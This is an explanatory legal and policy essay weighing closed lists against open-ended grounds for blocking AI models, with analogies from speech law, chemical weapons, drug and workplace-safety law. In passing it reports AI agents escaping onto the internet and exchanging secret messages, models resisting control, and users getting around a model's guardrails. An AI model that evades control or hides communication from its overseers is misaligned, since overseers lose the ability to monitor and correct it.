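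Due process also usually requires a hearing before the government takes something valuable, except in emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a mine immediately over an imminent danger, with a hearing afterwards. The word "imminent" in the closed clause fits that exception well. The hypothetical clause has no such word, so a Secretary who suspended a model first and heard the developer later would need to show separately that waiting was dangerous.

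Mark and Scher think an approval scheme would raise negligible due-process problems, but they advise Congress to specify what right a developer has and when it begins. For instance, a company that already holds a licence has a better claim to a hearing than one that has only applied.

### If releasing a model is speech

Courts are stricter about a broad ground when it controls speech. A rule that people need an official's permission before they speak is a "prior restraint", and the Supreme Court has long struck down such rules when they give the official too much discretion.

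In 1963, police in Birmingham, Alabama, arrested the civil-rights leader Fred Shuttlesworth for marching without a permit. City law allowed officials to refuse a permit for reasons of "public welfare, peace, safety, health, decency, good order, morals or convenience". In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction and held that such a permit law needs "narrow, objective, and definite standards". A power to block AI models that pose an "unacceptable risk to the public interest" rests on a standard no more definite than Birmingham's list.

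*City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988) is even closer. An Ohio city let its mayor decide which newspapers could put vending boxes on public property. The Court objected that the mayor could refuse a permit merely by stating that it was "not in the public interest". It also allowed the newspaper to challenge the law without first applying for a permit. If the same rule covered AI models, a developer could challenge the hypothetical clause before the Secretary used it.

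A court would examine the procedure for blocking a model as well as the standard. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, requires a decision within a short fixed time, a prompt court ruling, and proof from the censor that the film is unprotected. A closed list of risks doesn't help a law meet these requirements. The FRONTIER Act bars most court challenges to a provisional order, which can last 45 days. It preserves claims that the law itself is unconstitutional, but a developer who objected only to a particular order might have to wait. The MONITOR Act is even more like Maryland's film board because it would require a licence before any release.

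Mark and Scher think safety tests could avoid the procedures *Freedman* requires, because a "content-neutral" law, one that doesn't depend on what anyone says, does not need them. But in the case they rely on, *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court excused park permits from these procedures and still required adequate standards to guide city officials. A broad clause would therefore have the same weakness even if a court accepted that safety tests are neutral. The institute that supervised their analysis calls it "a starting point for future work" in Mark (2025), *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*.

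A closed list has a problem with content neutrality, because the FRONTIER Act's weapons pathway covers a model that gives people dangerous information, so whether the law applies depends on what the model writes. If that writing is speech, the government would have to satisfy strict scrutiny by showing that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think it could, and cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Court let Congress ban even peaceful training for terrorist groups. That case is only a partial match, because the ban applied to help given in coordination with particular foreign groups, while a chatbot answers the general public. Still, preventing mass deaths is about as compelling as a government interest can be. The pathways for autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control concern what a model does, so they should face an easier test.

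### Is it speech?

The best-known precedents come from the 1990s, when the US government treated encryption software much like a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. In 1999, a federal appeals court ruled for him, holding that his source code (the version that people write and read) was speech because cryptographers use code much as mathematicians use equations. The court also found that a licensing standard based on national security and foreign policy gave officials almost unlimited discretion.

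The ruling would strongly support a developer challenging a public-interest clause, but it has no legal force because the court withdrew it to rehear the case. The government then settled. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected, and that decision still stands. But the judges said that courts should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a third court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban was aimed at the program's function.

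#### Model weights

None of these cases concerned model weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights differ from source code because people don't use them to exchange ideas. A skilled engineer can read a training program but can't tell what a model's billions of weights mean by looking at them. Rozenshtein compares weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The appeals court in Bernstein's case expressly left object code out of its ruling.

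He also answers the claim that weights are expressive because people can study them to learn how a model works. He argues that the same reasoning would make a padlock speech, since people can learn how padlocks work by taking one apart. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) is more cautious and told the Commerce Department that it might need to tailor any rules on open models to the First Amendment.

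Rozenshtein has the better argument on weights, but he concedes that banning a model might still violate the rights of people who want to use it. He compares this to a video game, whose object code isn't speech but whose sale the government still could not ban. Most people who use a model do so through a chatbot over the internet and never handle the weights, so the dispute over weights matters mainly for open-weight releases.

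#### What a model writes

Whether the First Amendment protects a model's outputs is harder to settle. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide was not persuaded, at that early stage, that "words strung together by an LLM are speech". TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment*, a summary of a paper by Corbin Barthold, argues that this ignores the public's right to receive information, whoever or whatever produced it. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, answer that a model doesn't intend to communicate, so its output is not speech that readers could have a right to receive. Salib (2024) also denies that outputs are protected speech and warns that protecting them would endanger safety laws.

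Mark and Scher take a middle position, in which a model has no rights but a person who uses one to write does. Courts seem most likely to adopt this position. Someone who drafts a political leaflet with a chatbot is plainly speaking, and it would be strange if the government could forbid that because they used a chatbot. But that doesn't make every restriction on chatbots censorship. In *Lakewood*, the Court distinguished permits for newspaper boxes from ordinary building permits, which a newspaper also needs but which aren't closely connected with expression.

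A court's choice of comparison may depend partly on the ground. A law that stops models from attacking power grids looks more like a building code, while one that stops models for harming the "public interest" looks more like Birmingham's, because it could cover the opinions they express. The government would have its weakest case if it blocked a model for political persuasion, because the harm consists of people reading arguments and changing their minds. A Secretary who did so would be restricting what the First Amendment most clearly protects, and few judges would accept "unacceptable risk" as a sufficient standard.

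An order about internal use is much easier to defend. If the Secretary barred a company from letting the AI-research model in the opening example build its own successor, customers would keep their chatbot access and nobody would need permission to publish. The company could point out that training code is also source code, but the government would be regulating what the code does, as in *Corley*.

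### What better drafting can fix

Congress can address the delegation and vagueness objections without giving up a broad ground, but it would have to list some factors, require written reasons and punish companies only for disobeying an order. Under the major questions doctrine, a court may not read general words as letting the Secretary suspend a whole class of models or act over unemployment, so Congress should state those powers expressly if it wants the Secretary to have them.

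Delay or weak evidence could defeat an order under either clause, and a broad law could hold up better than the FRONTIER Act on these points. For example, a public-interest statute that guaranteed a court ruling within two weeks would satisfy *Freedman* more easily than a closed list with a 45-day wait.

The speech objection is different because its remedy is a more definite ground. A clause limited to "severe physical harm that independent tests have demonstrated, regardless of the views a model expresses" might survive in court. It would still cover mirror bacteria or a new kind of weapon, but not election manipulation or a bloodless coup. Congress could apply this narrower clause to public release and keep the wider wording for development and internal use, where speech is less of an issue.

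## The case for open-ended grounds

Careful drafting might get an open-ended ground through the courts, but Congress would also need a reason to want one. The usual reason is that nobody can list a danger before thinking of it. In steps, the argument is:

1. Some future models will have dangerous abilities that today's drafters did not foresee.
2. Congress takes longer to amend a law than a model takes to spread.
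3. Some of the resulting harm will be irreversible.
4. Officials can recognise such a danger when they see it.
5. The law should therefore let officials act before Congress has listed the danger.

A defender of closed lists could accept the first three steps and still reject the conclusion. If officials can't tell a real danger from an imagined one, they will mostly use a broad power to block the wrong models.

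### How quickly lists change

Leading AI companies keep their own lists of dangerous abilities and revise them often. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion from its first version until April 2025, when OpenAI removed the category and said it would handle the problem through other policies, such as its rules against using its products for political campaigning. That September, Google DeepMind made the opposite decision about nearly the same danger and added "harmful manipulation" to its equivalent policy, the Frontier Safety Framework.

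| Policy | Dangers it tracked |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Hacking; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Hacking; biological weapons; autonomy; AI research |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI research; harmful manipulation; misaligned models that resist control |

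Anthropic's October 2024 policy had formal thresholds for weapons and AI research, but for hacking it committed the company only to further study. Eighteen months later, the company held back Mythos because of its hacking ability. If Congress had copied those thresholds into a statute in 2024, the government would have had no ground for blocking Mythos.

Anthropic expects its June list to change too, but it proposes no regular review of the listed risks. It recommends a yearly review only of which companies the rules cover.

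These changes are weaker evidence of unforeseen dangers than they look. Google added a danger that OpenAI had already been tracking in 2023, and Anthropic knew about hacking when it left hacking without a threshold. The companies disagreed, or changed their minds, about how much a known danger mattered. Biological weapons and hacking appear in every row of the table, so a defender of closed lists can say that the main dangers on the lists have stayed the same.

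The Hugging Face breach is a better example of an unforeseen event. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents found their own way onto the internet and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages. No list mentioned agents that organise themselves this way, but the breach still fitted two of the FRONTIER Act's pathways because "evading control" is general enough to cover methods that nobody predicted. A closed list works badly only when the harm itself is of a new kind or when the drafters chose too narrow a word, as "weapon" is for mirror bacteria.

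### How slowly Congress moves

WLRN reported that in September, with several AI bills pending and industry leaders asking for a slowdown, the House had one week in session before a break that lasted until after the November election. House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI legislation could not be rushed. Users reported getting around Fable 5's guardrails within days of its release. If testers had found a new danger the week after the House left, it would not have been back in session to vote on it for well over a month.

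Congress can move faster in a crisis. It passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which had already killed nearly 3,000 people.

Whether Congress can act before a model spreads matters most for open-weight models, because a company can switch off a chatbot, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. A slow amendment does less harm if the company is willing to switch off its model while Congress debates, and an open-ended ground is for cases where the company is unwilling.

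### Irreversible harm

In October, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the company's draft bill by comparing an emergency block to court action over urgent workplace or chemical dangers. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, where it makes sense to weigh harms against benefits, but that a mistake with frontier AI could mean permanently losing control over the future. He wants officials to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards.

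A rough calculation shows how much this reasoning can justify. Suppose a 45-day block costs $1 billion, and a dangerous model would cause $500 billion of damage if nobody stopped it. Suppose also that an investigation during those 45 days has a 50% chance of exposing the danger in time. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, the block is worth its cost when p × 0.5 × $500 billion is more than $1 billion. That is true whenever p is above 0.4%, or 1 in 250. At that level, 249 of every 250 blocks would stop a harmless model and the policy would still break even. (All these numbers are invented.)

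Many people would find that many false alarms intolerable, and the calculation leaves out some of the harm they do. Mowshowitz himself says the June order against Fable 5 permanently damaged relations with allies and the reliability of American technology, so even a temporary block can do lasting harm.

Irreversibility is also a better argument for acting early than for acting on more grounds. The clearest irreversible harms are an engineered pandemic and a model that escapes permanently, and most lists already include both. A supporter of open-ended grounds must also argue that some unlisted harm would be equally permanent. The best candidate is probably a bloodless coup whose leaders use AI to stay in power.

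### Would officials recognise the danger?

Johnson has said Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the people building these systems to understand them, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. He was arguing against federal regulation in general, so his point would also count against a closed list, but it counts more heavily against an open-ended ground because officials would have to decide both what is dangerous and whether a particular model meets that description.

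The evidence from 2026 is discouraging. Sanders's office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its own agents had done. OpenAI had access to all of their activity, and an official outside the company would have seen much less. LawAI concluded that the June order "may or may not have been wise", depending on whose account of the vulnerability one believes. That order concerned hacking, a well-known danger that several organisations could test for. If informed observers can't agree on whether officials judged a familiar danger correctly, an unfamiliar one will be even harder to judge.

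But the argument works even if officials aren't very good at this. Suppose 1 in 100 new models has a severe danger that no list covers, and officials notice it 80% of the time but also wrongly flag 10% of harmless models. For every 100 models, they would flag about 10.7 on average, of which 0.8 would be dangerous, or roughly 1 in 13. Most of the flags would be false alarms, but the share of dangerous models would still be far above the 1 in 250 needed to justify a 45-day block in the earlier example.

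If only one model in 10,000 has an unlisted danger, about 1 flagged model in 1,250 is dangerous, and the blocks do more harm than good. The result depends heavily on how common unlisted dangers are, which nobody knows. If they are as common as 1 in 100, holding every new model for 45 days, whether or not officials suspect it, would still do more good than harm. That is an argument for routine testing before release, which doesn't require trusting officials' instincts.

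The calculation also assumes that officials' mistakes are honest, which the misuse argument gives reasons to doubt. The argument from unforeseen danger is weakest on this point. It supports letting someone act on an unlisted danger, but it gives little reason to let an official do so on personal judgment alone.

### What companies choose to test

A list of grounds can also affect which risks are tested for. Under Anthropic's June framework, developers and their outside evaluators would have to assess only the four listed risks. A company that wants to spend as little as possible on compliance would stop there, and finding something alarming beyond the list could bring it bad publicity and lawsuits. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who doubts that anyone will deal with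 the coming risks unless the law changes companies' incentives for "what they're testing" and what they fix.

An open-ended ground could make these incentives worse. If any danger can justify a block, any unusual experiment could give the government a reason to block the model. A cautious lawyer would advise the company not to run such experiments, or at least not to write down the results. Under a closed list, a company can study how persuasive its model is without risking the model's release.

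Congress could avoid this by requiring companies to test for a wide range of risks but letting the agency block a model for fewer of them. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes close, since its testers would look for scheming and threats to infrastructure but could not refuse a release. Anthropic's framework also leaves evaluators mostly free to publish their concerns, so they could warn the public about an unlisted danger even though the agency could not block the model because of it.

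### Who gains from a short list and a high floor

Each danger on a list means more testing for the companies covered and another possible reason to block a model. A higher severity floor makes a block less likely. AI companies therefore have an interest in a short list and a high floor, and some of them are helping to write the law.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, signed a letter to Senate leaders in September with Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and other groups. They wrote that government, "not AI companies", should set binding safety standards, and that independent audits should be mandatory. They were addressing who writes the rules and did not ask for an open-ended ground. A government agency could also write a short list, but it would have no product to protect when choosing the items.

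The usual reply is that a company can propose a sound rule for selfish reasons. A reviewer at the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) took this approach to OpenAI's policy blueprint, asking what would make it work, whereas most press commentary had asked why OpenAI wrote it. The reviewer was fairly critical, arguing that the blueprint looks like a list of obligations but that many of them depend on other things being in place first.

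Although this is the right way to judge a rule's contents, the company's motive can still suggest where to look for gaps. Anthropic's interest doesn't prove its list is too short, but it is a reason to ask why the June framework included automated R&D and the October draft apparently omits it from the grounds.

### Critics of Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft drew strong criticism within a day of Politico's report. Mowshowitz collected much of it and added his own in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He thinks the company is more afraid of the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than of the government failing to enforce them against everyone.

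Charlie Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and gave Anthropic some credit for going further than other leading companies. He considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act mainly because it gives the government almost no power to make rules, while the Act gives it strong rulemaking powers, and because the draft's emergency power is weaker. He accepts that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to reduce both powers, because they would be the easiest for a hostile president to abuse.

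Bullock prefers the draft on some points, because it requires auditors to work with a company continuously and gives them better access to information. But it does not require them to hold a government licence. Reuters reported that the draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Bullock expects that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

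Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, thinks the draft would leave the public less protected than existing law does. He objects that an imminent risk above the severity floor would not be enough to justify a block. On his reading, the head of the agency must also explain in detail why no alternative would prevent the harm, and the court need not defer to that explanation. The court must also consider how a block would harm the developer, but it is not instructed to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.

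Calvin also thinks the draft would stop state courts from suspending a model to protect the public. Lawsuits in those courts may be the closest thing the United States has today to an open-ended ground for blocking a model. Mowshowitz reports that eight states are suing OpenAI and want a court to bar the company from further testing of advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. They also want to stop it from creating models capable of recursive self-improvement until it can ensure that such models share human values. No AI statute lists that ground. It is uncertain whether a judge would grant such an order, but on Calvin's reading, the draft would prevent a state court from enforcing one.

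Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, says the draft is weaker than some state laws on internal use, reporting deadlines and the types of risk covered. He also points out that in June Anthropic opposed overriding state law unless Congress passed something at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures.

Cimino accepted some of this. He said Anthropic would revise the part on state law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". He defended a meaningful burden of proof for blocking a model but agreed it should not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He also said the draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. If so, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face breach.

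He added that the draft does not replace export controls or the government's other national-security powers. This seems to conflict with Politico's report that no other federal agency could suspend a model. Both accounts may be right if restricting foreign access doesn't count as suspension. In that case, the Commerce Department could still send a letter like the one in June, and the draft would protect Anthropic less than the press reports suggest.

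Most of these critics want a lower floor, a lighter burden of proof or more room for the states. Only Bores mentions the types of risk, and a longer closed list might satisfy him. The critics' objections are good reasons to strengthen the draft, but Congress could accept nearly all of them without adding a catch-all clause.

### Bills that go further

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced on 23 September, would make a model's capability a sufficient ground for prohibiting it. The definition seems to have narrowed before they introduced the bill. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their statement on introducing the bill, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders,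 Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains".

A ban on AI that matches people at a broad range of tasks could cover products already on sale. Today's best models match people at many kinds of mathematics, programming and writing, and a court might call that a broad range. It would be harder to show that they exceed people in most domains, partly because nobody has a list of all domains. A court would also need to know whether "human" means an average person or an expert.

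The ban's second branch applies to systems capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. This branch sets no minimum number of deaths, so it would cover a bloodless coup, which the FRONTIER Act probably would not. The earlier summary also mentions "undermining" the government, a word broad enough for a hostile official to use against a model that criticises the president.

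The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. After that, companies would need authorisation to develop qualifying models and approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. Much of the discretion would lie in the department's rules, which would determine what a company must show to get approval. Casar says the bill would immediately halt AI that develops new AI in place of humans, so it would stop the AI-research model from the opening example without anyone having to predict what its successor might do.

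*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that employees of leading AI companies support the bill but that it is unlikely to pass. The bill was still in committee in November.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced a narrower ban in late September, which Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, calls the Human Control Over AI Act. It would prohibit self-improving AI until the federal government has safeguards in place. Common Dreams describes the target as AI that can improve itself and modify its objectives without human input. If the ban applies only to systems that can do both, it would not cover a model that builds a better successor but does not change its own goals.

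Khanna would also create an agency and place independent auditors who report to it inside every frontier company. Developers could face criminal penalties for disabling safeguards or for knowingly deploying an "unauthorized system". The second offence implies that some systems would need government permission. The grounds for refusal would be open-ended if the agency could refuse permission for any safety reason, but much closer to a closed list if it had to use a fixed set of tests.

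Senator Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. The bill's title suggests duties to manage risk, but it doesn't show whether the bill includes a power to block a model or which dangers would count.

A law can also give the government strong power over releases but list very few grounds for using it. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to submit covered models to the National Security Agency (NSA) before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the NSA would look only for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.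 It would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The AI-research model would pass this review unless its research ability also gave it one of the listed abilities.

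## What other fields show about lists and general clauses

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. Lawmakers decide in advance what a rule requires, but they leave much of what a standard requires to whoever decides the case. "No driving above 55 miles per hour" is a rule, and "no driving at an excessive speed" is a standard. A catch-all clause is a standard, and a closed list is more like a rule, although the FRONTIER Act's list still contains standards such as "material".

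### Deciding early or deciding late

The usual way to choose between a rule, such as a list, and a standard, such as a general clause, comes from the economic analysis in *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992). A rule takes more work to write because lawmakers have to study the problem before they know which cases will come up. A standard takes more work to use because everyone who wants to obey it has to predict what it means, and a court or agency then has to decide. The choice therefore depends largely on how often people will need to know what the law requires.

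Suppose a detailed rule costs $20 million to write and $0.5 million each time somebody applies it, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $5 million each time. After n cases the rule has cost 20 + 0.5n and the standard 1 + 5n, in millions. The standard is cheaper for up to four cases, and the rule is cheaper from the fifth. (The numbers are invented.)

On this reasoning, a law should have a specific rule for hacking, because the question comes up with every new frontier model. Mirror bacteria might come up once or never, and there may be hundreds of dangers like that, so most of the work of writing a rule for each would be wasted. Lawmakers can't write a rule for a danger that nobody has thought of.

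The choice between a rule and a standard is less clear when the harm is grave. High stakes can justify the work of writing a detailed rule even for something rare, which is one reason nuclear power stations have so many. The meaning of a standard also often becomes clear only after somebody has acted, which is too late if the harm is permanent. This objection is weaker against a power to block a model before release, because an official can apply the standard before anyone is hurt, though the developer may have spent billions of dollars by then.

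A vague standard also costs more when more people have to interpret it. Millions of drivers would have to work out what "excessive" means, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they can all afford lawyers. A catch-all clause therefore compares better on cost in AI than in traffic law. However, this comparison is based on the assumption that officials are trying to find the right answer, so it leaves out the harm an official could do by using a vague standard to punish a company.

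### Chemical weapons: a ban by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a purpose the treaty permits, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and the types and quantities held fit that purpose. The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, but a chemical doesn't have to be on one to be illegal as a weapon. The schedules mainly determine what governments must declare and what the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects.

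In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, a nerve agent from a family that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. The Skripals survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died in July after spraying herself with the poison from a discarded perfume bottle. Novichoks weren't on any of the treaty's schedules, but the attack still broke its ban because poisoning someone is not a permitted purpose.

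It took another two years to update the lists. According to the Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC*, the OPCW's Executive Council recommended a joint American, Canadian and Dutch proposal in January 2019. In February it considered but did not recommend a Russian proposal that also covered carbamates, some of which the United States had researched as weapons during the Cold War but never developed. Member states approved the joint proposal and a revised Russian one that November. Chemistry World reported that these were the first additions since 1997. They took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack (OPCW, 2020).

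According to the same note, listing added a duty to declare the chemicals and accept inspections. The Wire quoted Alastair Hay, a toxicologist who attended the meeting, as saying the OPCW could now "keep tabs on these chemicals".

Chlorine shows why the Chemical Weapons Convention needs a general clause as well as lists. Waterworks and factories use too much chlorine for inspectors to track, so it isn't on any of the treaty's lists. The general clause still made it a chemical weapon when Syrian forces dropped cylinders of it on towns.

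A ban based on purpose would do much less for AI than for chemical weapons, because AI developers almost never intend to help terrorists. The usual worry is that they will release something dangerous for ordinary commercial reasons. The Chemical Weapons Convention's limit on quantities can also expose a false claim about purpose, since medical research doesn't require a tonne of nerve agent. It is hard to think of a similar check for a model that finds software flaws, because defenders and attackers want the same ability. The Convention is better evidence for the narrower point that a list that is updated slowly does less harm when the ban doesn't depend on it. It is not evidence that a broad ban prevents attacks, since the ban already covered Novichoks when one was used in 2018.

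### New drugs: designing around the list

Lists work less well in drug law, because people design products to escape them. A chemist can change a few atoms in a banned molecule and get an unlisted drug with much the same effect.

#### The American answer: similar to something listed

Congress responded in 1986 with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act. It treats an unlisted drug meant for human consumption like the most tightly controlled drugs if the drug meets two conditions. Its chemical structure must be "substantially similar" to that of a listed drug, and it must have a similar or stronger effect, or the seller must claim that it does. The Act works much like a residual clause, since an unlisted drug has to resemble a listed one.

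Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts", stimulants he labeled as not for human consumption. The lower courts held that prosecutors only had to prove that he meant people to consume them. In June 2015 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and sent the case back, as SCOTUSblog's *McFadden v. United States* records. Prosecutors also have to prove what the seller knew. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS clarifies the knowledge requirement applicable to prosecutions* (2015) explains that they can show either that he knew the law controlled the substance, even if he didn't know which substance it was, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue of a controlled drug, even if he had never heard of the Analogue Act.

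The ruling reduces the risk that a general clause will catch someone who couldn't have known, but it does not settle what "substantially similar" means. NACDL, the defence lawyers' association, argued in its brief in the case, *McFadden v. United States* (2015), that courts used markedly different tests for similar structure and that scientists had no agreed test either. The association was on McFadden's side, but its complaint is serious, because two chemists can agree on every atom in a molecule and still disagree about whether it is "similar" to another.

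The "comparable severity" test in SB 1047 would have led to similar arguments, though deaths and dollars at least have units.

#### The British answer: anything with the effect

Parliament dropped the comparison in the Psychoactive Substances Act, in force since 26 May 2016. The Act covers any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. It exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, medicines, ordinary food and drugs that other laws already control. The Home Office (2018) calls it a "blanket ban" on producing, distributing, selling and supplying such substances for human consumption.

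Before the ban, shops sold these drugs openly as "legal highs". The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018), which the Act required after 30 months, found mixed results:

- Shops largely stopped selling the drugs, but street dealers took over, at higher prices and potency, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Sales of ‘legal highs’ move to streets following head shop closures*.
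- Use among adults fell considerably, mainly because fewer people aged 16 to 24 took the drugs, as UNODC, the United Nations drugs office, summarises the review.
- Chemists kept developing new substances, and use of synthetic cannabinoids (laboratory-made drugs that act on the same receptors as cannabis) remained high among prisoners and homeless people.

In the Crime Survey for England and Wales, the share of people aged 16 to 59 who had used such a drug in the past year fell from 0.7% in 2015/16 to 0.4% in 2016/17. Among those aged 16 to 24, it fell from 2.6% to 1.2%. The survey covers households, so it misses most of the prisoners and homeless people among whom use stayed high. The overall share was already falling before the ban, from 0.9% in 2014/15.

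The Act's effect on deaths is harder to judge. Official statistics for England and Wales show 123 registered deaths involving these drugs in 2016, 61 in 2017 and 125 in 2018. The review came out after the fall in 2017 but before the 2018 deaths had been counted. Transform, which campaigns for legal regulation of drugs, called the Act an extensive failure in *Psychoactive substances act* (2018) and said the "cat and mouse" game with chemists had continued.

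That criticism confuses the law's coverage with its effect on the supply of drugs. New drugs kept appearing, but the general wording was meant to bring them under the law, and it did. A longer list would not obviously have done more to reduce supply.

The British wording also moved some disputes from the ban to its exemptions. In 2017 a trial over the supply of nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, collapsed because the judge thought the gas was exempt as a medicine. The Court of Appeal soon ruled that gas sold for recreational use was not exempt. In 2023 the government added nitrous oxide to the older list under the Misuse of Drugs Act, which made it illegal merely to possess the gas for that use. According to a government answer on Parallel Parliament, other substances can be added to the list after expert advice, and the review found no evidence that the blanket ban had slowed this process.

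A blanket ban suits drugs better than AI, because Parliament could list the few psychoactive products it wanted to keep legal. A law that banned any AI model capable of serious harm would have to exempt a large part of the industry. Laboratories can also usually tell whether a substance acts on the nervous system, but nobody has a general test for whether an AI model is dangerous.

The difference between shops and street dealers may apply better to AI models. A company that sells access to a frontier model has an address, a bank account and investors, so it would probably obey an order, much as the shops did. People who copy open-weight models from one another are more like the dealers.

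### Workplace safety: a general duty with four tests

American workplace law combines thousands of detailed standards with one general duty. Under the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, employers must keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that cause or are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. A House committee explained that the clause was for employees whose working conditions were so unusual that no standard yet covered them.

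In February 2010, during a show at SeaWorld in Orlando, a killer whale called Tilikum dragged the trainer Dawn Brancheau into the pool, and she drowned. No safety standard dealt with killer whales. OSHRC's *SeaWorld of Florida LLC*, the decision under appeal, records that inspectors cited SeaWorld under the general duty clause for the danger to trainers, and under a specific standard for two stairways without proper railings. An inspector could prove the railing violation largely by looking at the stairs.

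To prove a breach of the general duty, the Labor Department has to establish four things, which the D.C. Circuit's *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez* (2014) sets out:

1. an activity or condition in the workplace presented a hazard to an employee;
2. the employer or its industry recognised the hazard;
3. the hazard was likely to cause death or serious physical harm, or actually did;
4. there was a feasible way to remove it or materially reduce it.

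SeaWorld disputed the second and fourth. It argued that its training of whales and staff had controlled the danger, so no recognised hazard remained. The court ruled against it by two votes to one, relying partly on SeaWorld's own records. The company had special rules for Tilikum, who had already killed a trainer in 1991, and its incident reports described whales that attacked without warning or ignored emergency signals. On feasibility, the court noted that SeaWorld had already begun keeping trainers further from the whales. It also rejected SeaWorld's claim that the clause was too vague to give fair notice.

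These tests do restrain officials. In an earlier case that SeaWorld relied on, the department wanted postal workers to wear a different kind of reflective clothing. It lost because it had not shown that cars hit workers who wore the existing kind, or that the new kind would have helped.

#### Kavanaugh's dissent

Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the appeals court, dissented. He thought the department should not regulate dangers that are a normal part of a sport or show, and compared close contact with whales to tackling in American football and speed in motor racing. Seyfarth's *DC Circuit Denies Review of OSHA Citation Against SeaWorld* (2014) quotes his central question: "who decides that the risk to participants is too high?" In *Judge Kavanaugh’s Dissent in OSHA Case Reflects Deep Skepticism* (2018), the law professor Ruben Garcia interpreted the dissent as a sign of general distrust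 of agencies that enforce workplace protections.

Kavanaugh's objection that a general clause lets an official regulate activities Congress never discussed applies well to AI, and he now sits on the Supreme Court, where he could apply the same reasoning to an AI order. The part of his argument about willing participants does not apply, because people whom a dangerous model might harm have not agreed to the risk.

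#### What "recognized" would mean for AI

A clause like this would cover dangers that experts know about but Congress hasn't listed. Automated AI R&D is a good example. Anthropic and OpenAI both list it as a danger, so an official could easily show that the industry recognises it. The clause would not cover a danger nobody had recognised, which is what supporters of open-ended grounds worry about most.

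SeaWorld kept detailed incident reports to improve its training, and the government used them to prove its case. The decision therefore gives AI companies a reason to write less down, which is the problem with open-ended grounds described earlier.

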